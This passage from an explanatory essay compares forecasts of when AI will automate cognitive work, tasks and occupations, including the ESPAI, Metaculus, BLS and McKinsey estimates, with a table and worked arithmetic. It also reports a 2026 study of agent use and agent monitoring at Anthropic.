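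Anthropic shows what can happen in a company with few barriers to adopting AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. But human attention now limits what the agents achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents.

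A fast-growing AI company is unusual, and its hiring could hide a good deal of automation. Still, the finding suggests that quick adoption doesn't immediately remove the need for people. The new monitoring work would disappear if agents could check their own work as reliably as people do.

The dispute over adoption matters greatly for forecasts of employment but has no bearing on the date of FAOL.

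### The forecasts side by side

The table adds the two ESPAI dates and McKinsey's estimate of what 2024 technology could do.

| Forecast | What it measures | Result | Treatment of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | When machines can do most cognitive work | Medians on an axis from 2026 to 2046 | Leaves out physical work and allows some cognitive work to remain |
| *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | When most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Leaves out physical work and up to 10% of tasks in each office job |
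| ESPAI, HLMI | When machines can do every task | 2047 | Includes all tasks, but does not ask about the hardest |
| ESPAI, FAOL | When machines can do every occupation | 2116 | Asks directly about a last occupation |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Cognitive work done with AI | 48% in 2030 | Assumes that physical occupations are unaffected |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario | Adults working or looking for work | 55% in 2050 | Includes robots, but combines feasibility with adoption |
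| Metaculus | Change in US employment | −2.2% by 2035 | Covers all jobs, but combines feasibility with adoption |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Change in US employment | About +3% over ten years | Covers all jobs, but combines feasibility with adoption |
| McKinsey | Hours that 2024 technology could automate | 57% | Leaves 43% of hours, with no date |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the second column. One person could consistently believe that by 2035 machines will be able to do all cognitive work but employment will have fallen by only 2%, and that the last trade will not be automated until 2110. This person would seem to be among the boldest or the most cautious forecasters, depending on the question. To see how employment could fall so little, suppose cognitive work is 62% of all work, employers use AI for a fifth of it, and half of that use replaces people. Machines have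 then taken over about 6% of all work. If new tasks and higher demand make up for two thirds of this, employment falls by 2%.

A forecast's date can depend much more on the endpoint being forecast than on who answers. Experts and superforecasters are three years apart on the panel's AGI question, while ESPAI's dates for automating tasks and for automating occupations are 69 years apart.

But a harder endpoint doesn't always get a later forecast date. HLMI is forecast for 2047, while the panel's answers imply even odds of AGI only around 2057, even though HLMI is the stricter standard and includes physical work. The surveys asked different people, and the panel was asked when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. A forecaster therefore can't estimate how much longer physical work will take to automate by subtracting one survey's date from the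 other's.

Forecasters still disagree when they forecast the same endpoint. The median expert's own middle range for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for employment in 2035 spans about 16 percentage points, or 11 if AI stagnates, so knowing that AI would stop improving would remove only about a third of the spread. The rest would come from uncertainty about adoption, demand and the wider economy.

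We cannot tell from the 2026 forecasts how much of the disagreement is about the last occupations to be automated, because none of the forecasts includes a question about them. Two people who both expect machines to master cognitive work by 2035 could differ by fifty years on when roofing or violin making will be automated, and their published forecasts would look the same.
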